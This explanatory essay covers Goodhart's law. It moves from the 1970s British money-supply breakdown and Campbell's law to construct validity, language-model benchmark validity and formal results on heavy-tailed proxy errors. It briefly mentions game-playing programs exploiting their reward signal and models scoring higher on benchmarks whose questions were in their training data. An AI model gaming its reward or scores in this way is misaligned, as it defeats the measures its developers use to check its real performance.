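# Can goals be measured, and can revised proxies guide us despite Goodhart's law?

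## What does Goodhart's law say, and what is it about?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it to guide their decisions. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked at the Bank of England in the 1970s. The idea has since spread from monetary policy to schools, hospitals, research funding and the training of AI systems. The sentence about measures and targets that people usually quote as the law is not Goodhart's, and it goes well beyond what he claimed.

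A school history exam illustrates the terms. Parents and teachers want pupils to learn history. This is the *goal*, the outcome that someone wants, whether or not anyone can state it fully or put a number on it. The school can't observe learning directly, so it sets a two-hour exam and marks it out of 100. The exam is a *measure*, a procedure that assigns a number or grade to something. The school uses this measure as a *proxy* when it judges learning by the marks because they are easier to observe.

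Suppose the exam has 20 questions, drawn from 500 that the syllabus would support. A pupil who has no idea which 20 will come up has to study broadly, so her mark is a fair estimate of how she would have done on the other 480. Now the school ties teachers' pay to the average mark. This makes the mark a *target*, meaning a measure to which someone has attached rewards, penalties or a search procedure. Teachers start looking for ways to raise it, which include giving better lessons and drilling the questions that come up every year. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard people or algorithms search for ways to raise the measure. A small bonus may lead a teacher to add a revision class, while a teacher whose job depends on the marks has reason to look much further. Goodhart's law is the tendency of the marks to stop tracking the learning as this search goes on.

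### The British money supply

Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, not schools. In September 1971 the British authorities introduced a reform called Competition and Credit Control. It removed the direct ceilings on bank lending and ended the agreements by which the large clearing banks fixed their interest rates. It also gave interest rates a greater role in policy, as the Bank of England's 1973 speech *Does the money supply really matter* explained.

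To conduct policy through interest rates, the Bank had to know how much money people would choose to hold at a given rate, and its economists had reason to think they knew. *The importance of money* (Goodhart and Crockett, 1970), a Bank research paper, had reviewed the published estimates and added new ones. Two years later a colleague, L. D. D. Price, judged such equations accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (Hacche, 1974) quoted his judgment and checked how well the equations had performed.

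The equations are worth a look, because they are what Goodhart meant by a statistical regularity. In the form that Hacche used,

log M = b₀ + b₁ log Y + (1 − g) log P + b₂ log(1 + r) + g log M₋₁

where M is the money that people hold, M₋₁ is what they held a quarter earlier, Y is real spending, P is the price level and r is an interest rate. The number g sets the speed of adjustment. For M3, or broad money, which includes interest-bearing bank deposits, g came out at 0.64, so in each quarter people closed about 36% of the gap between the money they had and the money they wanted. A 1% rise in real spending went with a rise in M3 of 0.16% in the same quarter and 0.45% in the end. If those numbers hold still, a central bank can run the equation backwards. It picks the growth of money that fits the spending it would like to see, and sets the interest rate that should produce it.

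The authorities tried to steer the monetary aggregate M3. In these years they went from watching it as an indicator to using it as an intermediate variable to influence spending and inflation, although Britain had not yet published a formal target for it.

Hacche fitted his equations to data from the end of 1963 to the autumn of 1971 and then used them to predict the next ten quarters. M3 grew faster than predicted in nine quarters, and in eight of those nine the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, which was just under 1%. The equation for companies' holdings was the least accurate, with an error of more than 11% in the third quarter of 1973. The equation for M1, a narrower aggregate made up roughly of cash and current accounts, had significant errors in only two quarters. The link between M3 and spending was loose even in the earlier period. Hacche's estimated coefficient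 on real spending for that period was not significantly different from zero, which he attributed largely to his method of estimation.

Goodhart looked back on this in a paper for a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984). He called the experience of running the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy". In the same paper he offered "Goodhart's Law": "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

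Goodhart later told the story in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reference entry. Several countries had adopted monetary targets in the early 1970s, and each tended to pick the monetary aggregate that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Some of that was to be expected after an oil shock, a property boom and bust, and a jump in inflation. But Goodhart was struck that the breakdowns looked worst for the aggregates that the authorities had chosen as targets.

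The British episode supports Goodhart only in part. Hacche attributed the breakdown to the reform itself. After 1971 the banks began to compete for large deposits and to issue certificates of deposit in their own names. This made interest-bearing money more attractive to hold, but the old equation had no term for the interest it paid. When Hacche added the rate on certificates of deposit, the growth of M3 became easier to explain. M1 held up better than M3, as Goodhart's remark would lead one to expect, but M3 also contained the deposits the reform had affected, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of steering from the effect of the new rules. Opinion at the Bank was also unsettled on whether M3 was a special case. *A transactions demand for money*, a later article from the Bank, described a general view that the breakdown had occurred under every definition of money, and then questioned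 that view for M1.

Goodhart calls his law a humorous throwaway line based on "some limited empirical observation". He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, the American economist Robert Lucas's argument that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of that argument and is a little more general, since officials who have set a target also have an incentive to show that they have met it. They may change their own conduct or ignore others' manipulation of the figure. In an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*, he said he is better known for the line than for "hundreds of more serious academic articles".

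### Campbell, Hoskin and Strathern

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, had independently developed a similar idea about social indicators, such as crime rates and test scores, in formulations going back to 1969. He wrote in the mid-1970s that the more officials use an indicator to make decisions, the stronger the "corruption pressures" on it become, and the more likely it is to damage the activity they set it up to monitor. He counted these two effects as separate laws.

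He used police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a force solves, as an example of both. Under pressure to raise the rate, officers could put off recording a complaint until they had solved it, which makes the rate misleading. A burglar could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to old unsolved burglaries. These bargains distort justice as well as the rate, because burglars who confessed to more crimes got better deals, and some of the confessions were probably false.

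In another of Campbell's cases, private contractors in Texarkana taught children who had fallen behind at school, and were paid according to how much each pupil's test score rose. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. When this came out, they replied that the goal they had agreed to was, by definition, a higher score on that test. In the terms set out above, this confuses the target with the goal. The schools wanted the children to learn, and wrote a score into the contract because they could not specify the learning itself. Campbell thought that achievement tests might well be good indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but that they lost their value when the score became the aim of the teaching. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

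The best-known wording came later, from writers on accountability. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, gave Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern took it from Hoskin in *'Improving ratings'*, her 1997 paper on audit in British universities, and wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She too was thinking of examinations, and observed that the more everyone expects students to get an upper second-class degree, the less anyone can learn from that degree about a particular student.

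These are three different claims, and a case can support one without bearing on another. Goodhart's is about a correlation. The money equations could fail without anyone falsifying a figure, because M3 could still accurately count the deposits and cash it was supposed to count while failing as a guide to spending. Campbell's claim is about how people with a stake in a number distort it and their own work. It gives no reason to expect much trouble with a number that nobody has a motive to distort, and he offered Chicago as an illustration. People there widely trusted the census, which had few safeguards but had until recently played little part in political decisions. They were suspicious of the vote counts, which had elaborate safeguards but decided who got jobs and money. Campbell thought both the trust and the suspicion were justified.

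Hoskin's and Strathern's sentences cover any measure of anything and drop Goodhart's "tend to". That version is easy to refute. In *goodhart as epistemologist*, Dan Davies, a writer on economics and management, gives the example of a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and also keeps it at a target, without making temperature a worse measure. Davies reads Goodhart's original remark as a warning about steering a complex system by proxies for internal states that nobody can observe. He mistakenly places the British failure in M0, the monetary base, when the Bank's own 1974 figures place it in M3. But his reading fits what Goodhart wrote much better than Hoskin's and Strathern's sentences do.

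None of the three is a theorem. A theorem would derive the proxy's failure from assumptions about how it relates to the goal and how hard someone pushes on the proxy. Goodhart's evidence came from a few countries over a few turbulent years, and Campbell's from a collection of cases. That is enough to establish a tendency worth worrying about, but not how often proxies fail, how quickly, or under how much pressure. Goodhart's law is therefore a reason to check a particular proxy, which may turn out to be sound.

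### An argument for keeping proxies

If the law is only a tendency, there is room to defend proxies, and a short defence appeared in October 2025 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Under a comment by ivanbelenky about game-playing programs that exploit their reward signal, a user called Eisenstein wrote that trouble is inevitable when nobody can measure the goal directly, as with education or public health. We should keep such goals anyway, Eisenstein thought, and change the incentives when they start to do harm. Another user, godelski, agreed and took the point further. The argument runs as follows:

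1. Nobody measures a goal directly. In an earlier comment godelski had held that this is so even for length and time, where a tape measure and a stopwatch stand in for the thing itself.
2. Proxies are useful guides all the same. The better a proxy lines up with what we want, the less we have to interpret its readings, and even a poorly defined aim can help.
3. They improve as we learn. People set out with a rough idea of what they are after and refine it as they make progress.
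4. In this they resemble software tests. A programmer cannot write a test for a bug that she does not know about, so a program that passes its tests may still have bugs. The tests are evidence all the same, and they narrow down where the bugs can be.

The first step uses the word "proxy" too broadly by applying it to a tape measure, which does not become less accurate when someone is paid to build a longer shelf. Another user, AnthonyMouse, raised a similar objection, that Goodhart's law would apply even if distance could be measured exactly, because people who have to hit a target will sacrifice whatever the target leaves out. godelski replied that the same thing can happen when people act in good faith and are trying to interpret the measure. A further objection, that a firm can count its revenue exactly, affects the first step but not the other three.

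The third step matters more than its brevity suggests. The original comment describes refining *goals* along the way, but a school that finds a better test of historical understanding has improved its proxy, which is different from deciding that it would rather have good marks. The second step is safest when nobody is optimizing for the proxy. Once the proxy becomes a target, there is reason to expect it to become less reliable. Whether it remains a useful guide then depends on whether people can notice the decline and repair the proxy faster than the pressure degrades it.

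## Can the goals that matter be measured directly?

The defence of proxies begins with the claim that nobody measures a goal directly. This is true if "directly" means without instruments, theory or judgement, but in that sense measuring length with a tape measure is also indirect, just as testing knowledge with a history exam is. Whether people can rely on a measure as a target depends more on what lies between it and the goal than on whether it is indirect.

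How directly a goal can be measured varies a good deal. Physicists measure lengths with instruments and theory. Accountants count sales, and registrars count deaths. Teachers and psychologists infer learning or intelligence from indicators such as written answers. Wellbeing and fairness pose a further difficulty because people disagree about what they consist of, and so about what a good measure should capture.

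### Lengths

godelski used the metre as an example, and its official definition bears the point out. According to BIPM's *SI unit*, the page on the metre from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, a metre is the distance that light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. The second, in turn, depends on a frequency of the caesium atom. Nobody can hold that definition up against a table. Britain's National Physical Laboratory, NPL, describes two ways of putting it into practice. One is to send a pulse of light along the length, time it, and multiply by the speed of light. Light crosses a two-metre table in under seven billionths of a second, so a timing error of one billionth would put the answer out by 30 cm, and the method is easier to use over long distances. The other is interferometry, which measures a length in wavelengths of light from a stable source.

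Philosophers have nevertheless treated length as the model of direct measurement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the physicist Norman Campbell called a measurement "fundamental" if it does not involve measuring anything else. A carpenter can find a table's length by laying identical rods end to end along it and counting them, but to find a density he has to measure mass and volume. Even measuring length with rods requires some theory, because a metal rod lengthens as it warms, and a careful measurer corrects for this with an equation for thermal expansion.

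Directness is a poor guide to a measurement's quality. The philosopher Henry Kyburg called a measurement direct if it needs only unaided observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* explain that, by this definition, scratching one mineral with another measures hardness directly, while a balance measures weight indirectly, through the angle of its arms. But the balance gives more information, because it can show that one object is twice as heavy as another, while the scratch test only ranks minerals by hardness.

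So godelski is right that we know lengths through instruments and theory, but that doesn't make length a bad measure under pressure. Suppose a buyer pays a carpenter by the centimetre for a table. To earn more, he has to build a longer table or interfere with the measuring, perhaps by supplying a tape whose markings are too close together, and the buyer can bring her own tape. Physical sources of error give him almost nothing to exploit, since a two-metre steel rule grows by only about a quarter of a millimetre when it warms by 10°C.

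Even if all measurement is indirect, it follows that all measures fail under pressure only if people can raise the reading without raising the quantity, and if doing so is easier than raising the quantity itself. This is often the case with exams, but not with measuring a table.

The buyer may still be unhappy with the table. A carpenter working on those terms has a reason to make it long, narrow and flimsy. The tape measures its length correctly, but she wanted somewhere for eight people to eat, and that depends only partly on length.

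### Parts of a goal and signs of it

AnthonyMouse, the Hacker News user who had objected to the tape measure, made a distinction in a later reply to godelski that fits the buyer's trouble. Some metrics measure a component of the goal. A spacecraft bound for Alpha Centauri has to go fast, since even at a tenth of the speed of light the trip takes more than 40 years, so speed is itself one of the things the passengers need. Other metrics measure a correlate, which tends to go along with the goal. A regulator who wants to reduce discrimination in hiring may compare each race's share of an occupation with its share of the population, but the shares can differ for reasons other than discrimination. AnthonyMouse used the word "proxy" only for correlates, but people can use either kind of metric in place of the whole goal, so both are proxies in the sense that matters here.

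A proxy that measures only part of a goal fails differently from one that merely correlates with it. If a space agency rewards only speed, it may well get a faster ship. The harm falls on *omitted features*, things that matter to the goal but are not in the proxy. In AnthonyMouse's example, these include room for the passengers, their survival and a price below 999 trillion dollars. With a correlate, the number can improve without any progress toward the goal. An employer could bring its overall shares into line by hiring more people from one group into its worst jobs, while its managers still turned away good applicants from that group for other jobs.

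In principle, we can avoid the problem with components by listing every one and making them all targets. AnthonyMouse thinks nobody can complete such a list, but people pursuing their own goals seldom need to, because many components are present by default and they notice when one is missing. That stops working when a contractor is paid to meet someone else's list. AnthonyMouse offered only examples as evidence, but the argument explains why the same short list might work for a man building his own boat and fail for a government buying one.

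### Sales, deaths and other counts

The claim that nobody measures a goal directly looks weakest when the goal is something people can count. The same length can be 2 metres or about 79 inches, but a count of 12 deaths doesn't depend on a choice of unit. Similarly, a firm with honest books can state its revenue to the penny.

Dan Davies, who used the thermostat against Strathern's version of the law, argues in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* that Goodhart's law applies only to the indirect measures that managers steer by. If a vaccination programme aims to reduce smallpox cases, the number of cases remains a good measure because it is the output the manager cares about. Davies says the same of inputs, the resources that the work uses up. In his view, neither outputs nor inputs are proxies, and nobody can game them. When teachers teach to the test, he would say that the school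 is testing the wrong thing.

Davies's remedy comes from Stafford Beer, a British management theorist. The manager agrees with a unit on what it will produce and what resources it may use, then lets it decide how to do the work. A manager who has to worry about Goodhart's law is probably interfering in the work of people she doesn't trust. Davies admits that hardly anyone has a completely trustworthy unit to delegate to. He recommends that everyone else use several overlapping measures, replace them regularly, treat them as a reason to investigate, and avoid attaching high stakes to them.

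A reader's comment under the post raises the good objection that health officials count only the smallpox cases someone has detected or reported, and can reduce that number by testing less or by frightening clinics out of reporting. Davies accepts that outputs may be hard to measure accurately, but he treats this as a separate problem from Goodhart's law. The problems aren't separate when the target itself makes clinics stop testing. The count then stops tracking the disease because it was made a target, which is what the law describes. The police clearance rates that Donald Campbell wrote about were also counts, and they became unreliable in the same way.

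The commenter also suggests that a count is better protected when the people judged by it don't produce it. A central bank can be responsible for consumer price inflation, but there would be obvious problems if it also compiled the inflation figures. The buyer who brings her own tape protects herself in the same way.

Whether something is an output also depends on whose goal it is. Another reader pointed out that people want 2% inflation because it has accompanied a good economy, and that this link may be weakening. Inflation is the output for an official who has to hit 2%, but for a citizen who wants a job and stable prices, it is partly a component of that goal and partly a correlate.

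Revenue is a clearer case. Suppose a shop buys kettles for £20 and sells 1,000 of them at £30, for revenue of £30,000 and a profit of £10,000. It then cuts the price to £18 and sells 3,000. Revenue rises to £54,000, but the shop loses £6,000. Both revenue figures are accurate. A salesman on commission may want only revenue, in which case revenue is his goal. The owner wants a business that makes money and survives, so revenue is one component of her goal. The objection that revenue can be counted exactly therefore correctly answers godelski's remark about metrics, but it doesn't give the owner a direct measure of what she wants.

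Deaths come closer to being something people care about for its own sake. Even so, a hospital can lower its death count by turning away the sickest patients, who then die elsewhere. The public wants fewer deaths than there would have been without the hospital. Nobody can count that difference, because one side of the comparison never happened, so statisticians have to estimate it by comparing similar patients.

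### Learning, intelligence and other inferred qualities

A school has to use what its pupils write to infer what they have learned. Psychologists have studied for decades when such inferences are sound. Their central idea is *construct validity*, or how well a measure captures the unobservable quality it is named for. A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave the classic account of it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They define a construct as an attribute that we suppose people have and that we expect to affect how they do on a test, such as anxiety or the ability to plan experiments.

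The history exam shows why psychologists needed the idea. Its 20 questions can be a fair sample of the 500, which Cronbach and Meehl call content validity. If the school wants to know which pupils will pass a history degree, it can wait and compare exam scores with degree results, which tests predictive validity. But the school may want to know how well a pupil understands history, and nobody accepts either the 500 questions or the degree as a full definition of understanding. The school then has no single standard to check the exam against, so it has to combine evidence from many partial checks.

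Cronbach and Meehl describe an imaginary test, X, whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none.) Anyone who only wants to predict sweating can use X without asking what it measures. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety is harder to justify, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would also sweat at the news.

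One check is convergence, meaning that X should agree with other measures of anxiety, preferably ones that work differently. In the example, it correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is. A second check is divergence, or discriminant validity, meaning that X should have little to do with measures of other things. It is almost unrelated to social class, vocational aims and values, which counts against the idea that it measures ambition. The theory of anxiety also predicts that anxious people will think less clearly under painful electric shocks, and X correlates 0.55 with how much worse students do under them. The theory further predicts that psychiatric patients with anxiety will score higher than psychopaths, and they do.

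A theory of anxiety connects these results, so together they support the claim that the test measures anxiety, though no single result settles it. Cronbach and Meehl call these connections a nomological network. When a prediction fails, the problem may be the test, the measure used to check it, or the theory.

They also wanted researchers to state a degree of validity instead of declaring a test valid. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with the other. For example, if creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the creativity test's reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with performance on laboratory problems that require some creativity, then at least 0.60², or 36%,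 of its variation probably does reflect creativity. The share due to creativity is therefore between 36% and 84%. That range is wide, but it is still evidence of what the test measures, and to that extent it supports godelski's view that an imperfect measure can be a guide.

All of this tells us how good a test is under the conditions in which researchers checked it, and those conditions can change. Cronbach and Meehl mention tests whose scores shift when the tester asks people to look good to an employer rather than to tell the truth. They also describe a check, from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen, that comes close to a test for Goodhart's law. Researchers coach some pupils for the test and see whether their schoolwork improves along with their scores. If it does, the test is a valid measure of intellectual functioning, but if only the scores go up, it is a poor one.

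The Ribbonfarm essay *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard* gives an example of coaching that would fail the check. A teacher tells pupils to try each multiple-choice answer in the equation until one fits, so they can get the mark without knowing how to solve it. The question may have been a good one before anyone taught the trick.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychometrician Denny Borsboom has proposed a stricter definition of validity, under which a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause the differences in scores. This definition shows how coaching damages a test, because scores then depend partly on whether pupils know the trick and not only on whether they can solve equations.

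Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Joel Michell goes further and argues that psychologists have never seriously tested whether the attributes they claim to measure are quantities at all. Borsboom and a colleague reply that researchers do test this indirectly, by checking whether people's answers fit a statistical model that assumes the attribute is a quantity.

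### Benchmarks for language models

AI developers have the same problem as the school. They compare language models using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a model's capabilities, unlike a person's height, as constructs. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should correlate, and the pattern of correlations should distinguish mathematical reasoning from other abilities.

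Benchmark authors do not always make such a case. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening out irrelevant articles with a language model left 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers chose 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

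Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. For example, alignment benchmarks often aim to measure harmlessness, which people define in different ways. Evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the articles, and 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities, which could be used to check convergence. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Tasks came solely from easily available data in 12.3% of the articles and partly from such data in another 27.0%. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

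Taking questions from a convenient source can unintentionally bias a benchmark. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition. Because contestants can't use calculators, the questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles large numbers.

They also examine GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, and find it generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but not as evidence of logical reasoning in general. Models also do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions were in their training data. This gap can arise without cheating, since researchers who keep trying to improve on a popular benchmark end up selecting methods that suit it. That supports godelski's remark that people acting in good faith can spoil a measure.

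The review shows what authors wrote about their benchmarks, but a benchmark may be sound even if nobody argued that it was. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The reviewers' judgements were somewhat noisy. On the 46 articles that Bean and colleagues had two people review, agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

### Wellbeing and fairness

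People who disagree about whether an exam measures historical understanding may still agree on what that understanding is, but people who disagree about fairness may disagree about the goal itself. Suppose a group makes up 30% of a town and 20% of the qualified applicants for a type of job, and gets 20% of the jobs. The result is fair if the group's share of jobs should match its share of qualified applicants, but if it should match the group's share of the town, the group has a third fewer jobs than it should. Both sides can accept every figure, so more accurate counting won't settle their disagreement.

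In the science of wellbeing, this sort of disagreement can easily pass for a technical one. In *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, the philosophers Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) accept in principle Cronbach and Meehl's method, under which a measure of happiness should fit what we know about happiness, including our theories of what it is. But they object that researchers check only the correlations and skip the theories.

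One of their examples is the Satisfaction with Life Scale, on which people judge their lives as a whole. Part of the original evidence for it came from 53 elderly people in Illinois, whose scores correlated 0.43 with interviewers' ratings of how active they remained and how much they directed their own learning. Psychologists regard that correlation as adequate, although by the arithmetic above the two measures share only about 18% of their variation. The ratings may also be a poor standard for the scale, because an old person can be inactive but content, and may not be doing badly.

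On another questionnaire, the PANAS, people rate how enthusiastic, alert and attentive they feel, among other things. Its designers started with a long list of English mood words and cut it down statistically. Alexandrova and Haybron point out that joy, cheerfulness, sadness and tranquillity are missing from the final list, though most people would think them more important to a happy life than being attentive.

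The two kinds of questionnaire can also give different results. Judgements of life as a whole correlate more strongly with income, while reports of feelings correlate more strongly with whether people had friends to count on or were treated with respect the day before. Some researchers have preferred life judgements because of their link with income. But if wellbeing consists in pleasant feeling, as hedonists believe, a weak link with income may be a fact about wellbeing rather than a flaw in the measure. Since researchers can't choose between the questionnaires from the correlations alone, Alexandrova and Haybron ask them to argue also for a measure's *normative validity*, meaning how well it reflects what is important about the thing it measures. Philosophers disagree about what is important too, so the argument may not end in agreement, but readers could at least see which view of wellbeing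 they were accepting along with the number.

Alexandrova sets out a more basic objection in *Is Well-being a Number?*, a later essay based on her 2017 book. Wellbeing includes many goods, such as health, love and achievement, and how much of each a person needs depends on her history and character. Alexandrova compares wellbeing to a stew, where adding more of an ingredient does not always help. Any scale that adds up the same goods by the same rule for everyone will therefore misdescribe some people. She thinks the objection is basically sound when the aim is to measure how well an individual's life is going, all things considered.

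Alexandrova denies that this rules out narrower measurements. Unaccompanied refugee children differ from one another as much as anyone else does, but nearly all of them need safety, sustenance and care. Those who lack these have very low wellbeing, which researchers can measure. A reader objected that wellbeing would then be measurable only as a box is, with several dimensions but no single size. Alexandrova replied that researchers can find a non-arbitrary rule for combining the dimensions for a particular kind of person in a particular situation.

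Her example shows only that we can recognise severe deprivation without a complete theory of wellbeing, because any plausible theory would count a cold, hungry and frightened child as badly off. It doesn't provide the rule, so a charity choosing between a shelter with better locks and one with kinder staff would still have to decide how much each matters to the children before it could score either shelter.

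## Why does optimising a proxy pull it away from the goal?

Optimising a proxy can pull it away from its goal for several unrelated reasons, some of which involve neither dishonesty nor a mistake. Sometimes the proxy only overstates how well things are going, and sometimes people end up worse off than if they had not optimised it.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which this can happen.

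*Regressional* Goodhart comes from luck. Suppose the school with the 20-question history exam gives prizes to the ten pupils with the highest marks. They probably know a lot of history, but they were probably also lucky with the questions, since luck helps put a pupil in the top ten. If they sat another exam with 20 new questions, their average would drop, even though nobody had cheated. Manheim and Garrabrant think that no inexact measure can avoid this effect. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to Garrabrant's earlier blog post on the four types, denies that it is Goodhart's law at all. That view has some merit because the prize-winners are still the school's best guess at its ten best historians, even though their marks exaggerate their lead over everyone else.

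*Extremal* Goodhart happens when selection reaches values of the proxy where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. An insurer who uses ordinary days to estimate how damage rises with measured wind speed will then underestimate the damage from the worst storms. Even when the gauge is accurate, the insurer's formula can be too simple. A straight line may fit a gentle curve over a short range, but anyone looking for the highest values the line predicts will end up far along it, where it no longer fits the curve.

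*Causal* Goodhart requires someone to intervene, whereas luck and unfamiliar territory can spoil a proxy even if people only choose among things that already exist. A company might use an accurate map of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and then build so many in one place that they slow the wind. Similarly, pupils who do well on one test tend to do well on another, partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in exam technique, scores may rise on both tests, but they will probably correlate less than before. The British money supply after 1971 seems to be another example, given Hacche's evidence that the authorities' own reform had made M3 more attractive to hold.

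*Adversarial* Goodhart requires other people with their own goals. The usual example is a story from colonial India, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed". The British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to kill them and collect it. It can also happen without a reward, because someone who knows which number an official will use to choose can make high values of that number coincide with what he wants.

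The mechanisms often work together. Teachers who drill the likely questions because their pay depends on the marks have an adversarial motive and a causal method. To estimate how much harm the mechanisms will do, we also need a model of the gap between the proxy and the goal.

### When the error has nothing to do with the goal

The simplest model is

score = goal + error

where the error is independent of the goal, so knowing one says nothing about the other. Suppose first that both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. What should we expect of a record that scores 4? It might have a goal value of 4 and no error, or a goal value of 2 and an error of 2. The even split is about 55 times as likely, because two fairly unusual values are much less of a coincidence than one extremely unusual value. The expected goal value is 2,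 and in general it is half the score.

The regressional effect alone makes the score overstate the goal by a factor of two here, and the gap between them grows as scores rise. But a higher score always predicts a higher goal value, so continuing to select for higher scores is still worthwhile.

Now suppose instead that the error is 0 for all but one record in a thousand, chosen at random, whose score is inflated by 100. The goal still follows a standard normal distribution. The table shows what happens as the cut-off for selecting records rises.

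| Cut-off score | Accurate records above it, per million | Inflated records above it, per million | Mean goal value of those selected | Mean goal value if the error were normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158,500 | 1,000 | 1.52 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 22,700 | 1,000 | 2.27 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 1,000 | 1.89 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 32 | 1,000 | 0.13 | 2.21 |

The mostly accurate score is much better than the one with normal error under mild selection, but it is almost worthless under strong selection, because all the inflated records pass the cut-off and very few others do. Raising the cut-off removes the records just above it, which helps only while their goal value is lower than the average of everything selected. In this example, raising it stops helping at a score of about 2.4.

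The inflated records would be hard to notice in ordinary use. A person who checked the score against the goal on 100 random records would have a 90% chance of finding none that were inflated and concluding that the score was perfect.

### Why the tails of the error matter

The two examples differ in the *tail* of the error, which is how often very large errors occur. Heights have a light tail, so if two strangers have a combined height of 4 metres, both are probably tall. Fortunes have a heavy tail, so if two strangers have a combined fortune of £1 billion, probably one is extremely rich and the other is ordinary. When the goal has a light tail and the error has a heavy one, an enormous score is evidence of an enormous error, but very little evidence of success at the goal.

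Comparing a record whose goal value is 1 with one whose goal value is 0 shows exactly where selection stops helping. The better record clears a cut-off of 10 only if its error is at least 9, and the worse one only if its error is at least 10. Selection favours the better record to the extent that errors of at least 9 are more common than errors of at least 10.

With normal errors, the better record is about 7 times as likely to clear a cut-off of 2, about 43 times as likely to clear a cut-off of 4, and nearly 15,000 times as likely to clear a cut-off of 10. Its advantage keeps growing, so selection keeps helping. With exponential errors, each extra point of error cuts the probability by the same proportion, so the advantage stays constant. If the better record is 2.7 times as likely to clear one cut-off, it is 2.7 times as likely to clear any higher one, so selection helps up to a point and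 then stalls. With power-law errors, doubling the size of an error divides its probability by a fixed number, and the advantage shrinks as the cut-off rises. If that number is eight, the better record is 8 times as likely to clear a cut-off of 2, but only 1.37 times as likely at 10 and 1.03 times as likely at 100, where the selected records are hardly better than a random draw.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) formally analyses whether score and goal still correlate among the top scorers in these cases. With normally distributed errors, the correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. With exponential errors and a goal that lies between 0 and 1, the correlation reaches zero and the expected goal value levels off. With power-law errors and the same goal, the expected goal value rises, then drops sharply,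 and ends where it would have been with no selection.

In the power-law case, the correlation between score and goal value among top scorers can become negative. When errors follow a power law, those that clear a higher bar tend to clear it by more. For one such distribution, among records that score at least 10, those with a goal value of 0 have an average score of 15 and those with a goal value of 1 have an average of 14.5, so a higher score within that group suggests a slightly lower goal value.

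El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for how selective we can safely be when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. If the proxy and the goal correlate at 0.9, selecting less than about the top half may be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed instead, their formula allows selection down to roughly one in 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99. How far a proxy can safely be optimised therefore depends on the distribution of its errors as well as its correlation with the goal.

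The rule for heavy tails has exceptions. When the goal also has a power-law tail, harm can begin much later. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, it begins only once selection is as strict as about one record in four million. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, very high scores come mostly from very high goal values, and the proxy gets better as selection gets stricter.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a related result for a wider range of distributions in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected goal value returns to its unselected average as the cut-off rises. If the independent error instead has a light enough tail and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal value grows without limit.

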